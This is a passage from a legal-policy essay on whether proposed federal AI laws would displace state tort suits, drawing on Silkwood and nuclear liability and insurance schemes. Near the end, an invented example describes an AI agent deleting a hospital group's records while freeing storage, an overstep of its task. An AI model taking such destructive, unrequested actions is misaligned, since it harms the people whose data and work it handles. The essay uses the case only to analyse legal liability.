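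Courts also have practical weaknesses. They act only after someone has been hurt, and a case can take years. Most cases settle, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. A person whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude from such problems that tort law cannot replace regulation. This does not imply that regulation should preempt tort suits, since removing the suits would not make a regulator any better informed and would leave some victims without compensation.

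Some supporters of preemption would leave tort law unchanged for now. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a federal transparency law for frontier developers that would preempt several categories of state AI legislation. In *Be It Enacted*, he expects existing common law to work well for the next few years but thinks Congress may eventually have to change it profoundly.

### Insurance, indemnity and a cap

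Proposals based on Price-Anderson keep liability but limit it. Trout would make frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict and capped, and would fall only on the developer, who would have to carry insurance.

Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A liability cap can therefore make a developer answer for more than it otherwise would, if the cap is well above the developer's assets and insurance is compulsory. Insurance also turns a vague future loss into a premium due now, which matters because the developers who get ahead may be those who most underestimate the danger. Trout doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects it would only reduce how much they build. Anyone who thinks the development itself is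 too dangerous may see that as a reason for a higher cap.

Trout also expects insurers to act as a kind of regulator. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers claims against nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect them. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also runs inspections. The institute once forced out a utility's top executives by taking warnings the utility had not acted on to its board and the NRC.

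The record is less reassuring about catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers are profitable and seem to price each reactor carefully, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. No accident has ever tested the upper layers of the American system. Henson reports that Three Mile Island, the costliest so far, led to $71 million in claims and legal costs, while more than $13 billion is now available for a single accident.

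Henson's plan would require AI companies to obtain a license and buy basic insurance. A pool funded by all of them would cover larger losses, and the companies would owe nothing beyond that. She notes that with tens of thousands of AI companies, the pool would be large. But nuclear operators run similar plants under the same regulator, so each has the ability and a reason to monitor the others. A small company selling scheduling software could do nothing about the safety practices of a frontier lab whose losses it had to share.

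The amounts would also be hard to set. In the 1950s nobody knew what a nuclear accident might cost, and according to Henson, Congress chose its $500 million indemnity partly to avoid frightening "the country or the Congress to death". For AI, even the event that triggers coverage is unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) anticipates disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", whereas instruments can measure a release of radiation.

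All these plans would displace some state tort law. Under Trout's, a victim could not sue another company that had carelessly modified the model, and nobody could recover more than the cap. But the plans also depend on lawsuits or other claims, since there is no point in insuring a liability that does not exist. White reasoned the same way about Price-Anderson in 1984. If Congress copied that act for AI without saying whose law governed the claims, courts could reasonably infer that it expected state tort law to continue.

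Federal indemnity would also conflict with the punitive damages Weil proposes, as Congress recognized in 1988 when it barred combining the two for nuclear companies. A statute could still combine punitive damages with private insurance, but it would have to specify whether the insurer could pay them.

### How narrow was nuclear preemption?

Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that Congress has never settled authority over an important new technology all at once. He was arguing against a proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. One of his examples is nuclear power. Courts held that federal law displaced state rules on building and operating nuclear plants and state rules motivated by concern about radiation, but many other state laws on nuclear plants remained in force. In his account, preemption came only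 after the federal government had decided how to regulate. He concludes that Congress should preempt no more state law than its own rules replace. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and usually supplies a federal rule when it preempts state law.

*Silkwood* supports Bullock's point about scope, although he does not mention the case. State tort suits continued even in nuclear safety, where federal control was supposed to be complete. The nuclear case fits less well with his account of timing, in which states experiment and Congress responds, as happened with electricity. The federal government started with a nuclear monopoly and let states in later, so they had little chance to experiment with safety rules. Congress and the courts did revise the arrangement repeatedly between 1957 and 1988, which better supports his view that the first division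 of authority need not be permanent.

### How well the analogy holds

The AEC licensed and inspected the Cimarron plant, but no federal agency licenses frontier AI. This difference makes *Silkwood* more useful to plaintiffs. If a jury could award damages despite an exclusive federal regulator, a court has even less reason to infer that Congress displaced tort suits when federal oversight is weak or missing. The lack of a regulator also weakens the objection that juries would second-guess expert officials, at least until Congress creates an agency with real authority over AI safety.

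The argument from the lack of a federal remedy applies well to AI. White thought Congress was unlikely to silently leave injured people with nothing, and the same could be true of an AI statute that set safety rules without providing compensation. But the argument would be much weaker if the statute created a federal right to sue or a compensation fund.

White's main evidence has no counterpart for AI. In Price-Anderson, Congress had arranged to pay for state suits over nuclear accidents, which showed that it expected them. If an AI statute were silent on state suits, a court would need other evidence of what Congress expected, and today's justices would look for it mainly in the text.

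Harm from AI is also harder to trace to its source, though not always. Plutonium is rare and closely tracked, so its source was never in dispute in *Silkwood*. If hackers use an AI model to break into a hospital, investigators may never find out which one. But Ramakrishnan cites recent suits by families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, and in such cases the company is known and the conversations may survive. The nuclear comparison can also make causation in radiation cases look easier to prove than it is, since people exposed to low doses struggle to show that radiation caused their cancer. These difficulties affect how much tort suits can achieve, but they are not evidence of whether Congress meant to abolish such suits.

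*Silkwood* cannot settle what Congress should enact now, even if the analogy between AI and nuclear power is close. White found only that earlier Congresses had chosen to let juries judge nuclear safety, and he did not find that the choice was wise. A Congress writing an AI law can choose differently.

Silkwood and its aftermath still offer practical evidence that tort suits can exist alongside exclusive federal regulation, an arrangement the nuclear industry has operated under for decades. They provide less evidence on whether large punitive awards are compatible with that arrangement, because the award against Kerr-McGee never took effect. They also show that preserving state law in general terms, as Congress did in 1988, can leave courts divided over the standard of care decades later.

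## What federal AI proposals would do to state tort suits, 2025 to 2026

Congress had not enacted any of the major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, so people harmed by AI still sue mainly under state tort law. Most of the proposals made before autumn 2026 would preempt some state AI statutes. Few would abolish ordinary tort suits, but the wording that preserves those suits varies by bill, and developers' lawyers would look for gaps in it.

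### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The broadest attempt was the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. The version the House passed in May would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. States could not have imposed requirements on AI, including civil liability, except under a generally applicable law that treated comparable products without AI the same way. Ordinary negligence law would have qualified for this exception because it applies to surgeons and truck drivers as well as software companies, but a state statute making only AI developers strictly liable would not have.

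In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective ones. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Plaintiffs would have little need to cite *Silkwood* against preemption, because the statute itself would preserve their state claims.

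In December 2025, President Trump tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, and a court blocked enforcement of the act within days. Andy Jung, who recounts these events for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), points out that such lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. They are even less useful against negligence law, which no legislature wrote for AI.

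In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens". Its framework would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws in areas such as child protection, fraud and consumer protection, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The framework is a set of recommendations, so Congress would still have to decide whether a large verdict counts as an undue burden.

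The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions but preserve the common law, which includes most tort law. This would nearly codify White's conflict test and leave judges to decide what counts as a conflict.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state AI laws by implication. For tort suits, *Silkwood* is a strong counterargument, because the suits in that case survived federal control much stronger than voluntary guidance.

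### How far would the June 2026 draft reach?

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, section 121 would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

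The bar would not apply to generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, or rules about what happens once a model is deployed. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists product liability claims among the preserved remedies.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praised the draft's federal safety rules but thought its preemption so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. No existing preemption clause uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so he looked at how courts had read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which the state could not do. By the same reasoning, the draft could preempt a state chatbot law if the only realistic way to comply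 was to retrain the model. Bullock expected the draft to preempt Colorado's law on automated decisions and a Texas law that, among other things, forbids building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought it might also preempt chatbot safety laws such as Idaho's.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, says that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI *model* development." The draft defines a model as a set of weights, the numbers that training produces. It treats a model as deployed once others can use it or combine it with other software. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is therefore not developing a model, and most state AI laws apply to such companies. Idaho's law, for example, puts its duties on whoever offers the chatbot, and they can meet those duties with filters, account settings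 and parental controls. On this reading, the draft would displace only a handful of state laws on frontier safety and training data.

The newsletter is right about companies that build applications. But Bullock had quoted the draft's full definition, and his point about retraining doesn't depend on the missing word. According to the reply, a court probably wouldn't apply the bar to such laws, though the reply doesn't rule it out. Trahan's office also listed part of a California law as preempted. The law requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Watermarking mostly concerns a deployed system's output, so the sponsors may have read their own clause more broadly than the newsletter did.

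Neither side applied its argument to jury verdicts. If a jury found a developer negligent for training a model in a way that made fraud easy, the developer could avoid another verdict only by training differently, so under Bullock's test the verdict would regulate model development. White's opinion would even help the developer, since he conceded that damages are in effect regulation.

The developer would probably lose anyway. Negligence law doesn't regulate model development "specifically", and the draft preserves common-law remedies. The developer might argue that "remedies" means only the money awarded, and that the duty behind it has to come from federal law, much as nuclear companies argue about radiation limits. That reading is strained because a court cannot award the remedy without finding that someone breached a duty. Congress could rule it out by preserving "common-law duties and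 remedies".

### The FRONTIER Act and the word "requirement"

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. The version that Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement that imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

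This preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it drops the three-year limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, warns that the preemption does not depend on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state transparency rules could remain permanently.

The July wording, in the FRONTIER Act, is riskier for tort suits in one respect. It includes the word "requirement" and drops the June draft's separate protection for common-law remedies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices covered negligence and strict liability claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, it held that a federal ban on certain state boating rules, worded as "a law or regulation", did not cover a negligence suit over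 a missing propeller guard.

Plaintiffs would have to rely on the exception for generally applicable requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". The exception should cover an ordinary negligence suit. It is less certain to cover a failure-to-warn suit, because telling the public about a model's dangerous capabilities resembles the disclosures that the bill reserves to the federal government. The plaintiff would argue that every manufacturer has a duty to warn, so the obligation is neither new nor aimed at AI. That argument would be weaker if judges created special duties for AI models, as Ramakrishnan proposes.

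The bill's treatment of auditors supports the plaintiffs. Licensed auditors would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims over a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Auditors would have little need for this immunity if the bill already barred state suits over AI catastrophes. White drew the same kind of inference in 1984 from the nuclear companies' waivers of state-law defenses. Because the drafters gave immunity only to auditors, a court could also infer that developers remain liable.

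As with nuclear claims since 1988, courts would decide the claim against auditors under state law, "unless such law is inconsistent with or preempted by Federal law". This exception is broader than the one in the nuclear statute, and would largely avoid a repeat of the dispute over radiation limits by resolving the question in the auditors' favor.

### Proposals from September to December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that relied mainly on two Senate aides. By this account, the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design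 them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether injured people could sue over the new duty or only the government could enforce it. If Congress created a federal duty of care without mentioning state negligence law, developers could argue that the federal duty had replaced the state one. That would repeat the dispute over radiation limits, except that a judge would find it much harder to measure conduct against "preventing catastrophic risks" than against a dose limit.

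Other proposals that autumn would make lawsuits easier. At the end of September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

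By December 2026, the leading proposals had also moved away from preemption. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers could point to little in it as a substitute for the state standard of care.

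The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before an advanced model's release, which makes it the closest of the three to nuclear licensing. A developer sued after approval could argue, much as Kerr-McGee did, that a jury should not second-guess the agency. *Silkwood* would be a useful precedent against that argument if the final text left any doubt about whether the act preempts tort suits.

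The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help plaintiffs who cannot identify what the developer did wrong, a common problem when a model behaves in ways nobody planned. If the bill advances, it will need to specify whether the developer's care affects its liability, whether punitive damages are available, and whether a plaintiff can bring a state claim alongside the federal one. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

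### One accident under four statutes

An invented example shows the effect of these choices. A federal agency evaluates a new model and finds no unacceptable risk. The developer releases the model, and an agent running on it deletes a hospital group's records while trying to free up storage. At trial, the hospitals prove that the developer's engineers had seen the model delete files this way in internal tests and that the developer released it without a fix. The jury awards $5 million in compensatory damages to cover the hospitals' losses and $50 million in punitive damages.

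*Silkwood* matters most if the federal statute is silent on tort suits. The developer would argue that Congress put the agency in charge of AI safety, and the hospitals would answer that even exclusive federal control of nuclear safety did not displace tort suits in 1984. The court would then look for an actual conflict and probably find none, because the agency permitted the release but did not require it, so the developer could have fixed the flaw first and still obeyed federal law. The result would be different if the agency had known about the flaw and ordered an immediate release, perhaps to get a security tool to hospitals under attack, because a verdict punishing that release would obstruct a federal decision.

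The hospitals might not collect the full $55 million even without preemption. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court warned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The punitive award here is exactly ten times, so a judge might reduce it. The *Silkwood* jury's punitive award was about 20 times the actual damages.

Suppose the federal statute has a savings clause, which preserves some state law, in this case "common-law remedies". The hospitals then no longer have to show what Congress expected but did not say, and the verdict probably stands. *Silkwood* still helps if the developer argues that the clause protects only compensation, since Justice White treated punitive damages as an ordinary part of state tort law. But federal law can still preempt a suit that conflicts with it, even with a savings clause. In *Geier v. American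 Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a suit over a missing airbag was preempted despite such a clause, because the suit would have obstructed a federal plan to phase in different kinds of restraint. The developer could also argue that passing the federal evaluation satisfied its duty of care. If the court agreed, the hospitals would get nothing, so a careful drafter would add that compliance is not a complete defense.

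Suppose a federal statute bars state rules on model development and has no savings clause. The hospitals claimed that the developer trained the model carelessly and released it without limits on deleting files. A court might treat the first claim as a state rule on development and allow only the second. The $5 million could survive if the jury clearly accepted the second claim, since the harm is the same. The $50 million would be at greater risk, because nobody could tell how much of it was punishment for the training. McKay ordered a new trial in 1985 for a similar reason, because the jury may have punished Kerr-McGee for an injury that the jury should have excluded.

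*Silkwood* gives the hospitals some support for reading "state rules" to mean statutes and regulations, since Justice White expected Congress to be explicit when it removed tort remedies. That support weakened in 2016, when the Court refused in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* to presume against preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause. Congress could write its own presumption into the statute. Jung quotes Anthropic as arguing that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

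**If a statute caps liability or makes compliance a defense**, the amount the hospitals receive depends on the statute's wording. If it limits punitive damages to twice the compensatory award, they receive $15 million. If it makes compliance a defense to punitive damages alone, which is close to what Powell wanted in 1984, they receive $5 million. If it makes compliance a complete defense, they receive nothing.

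Even then, the developer would have to prove that it complied. If the AI statute imposed a duty as broad as Kerr-McGee's duty to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", meeting a numerical limit might not be enough, as Theis held in *Silkwood*. If the developer had withheld internal test results that the statute required it to share with federal evaluators, the defense would fail.
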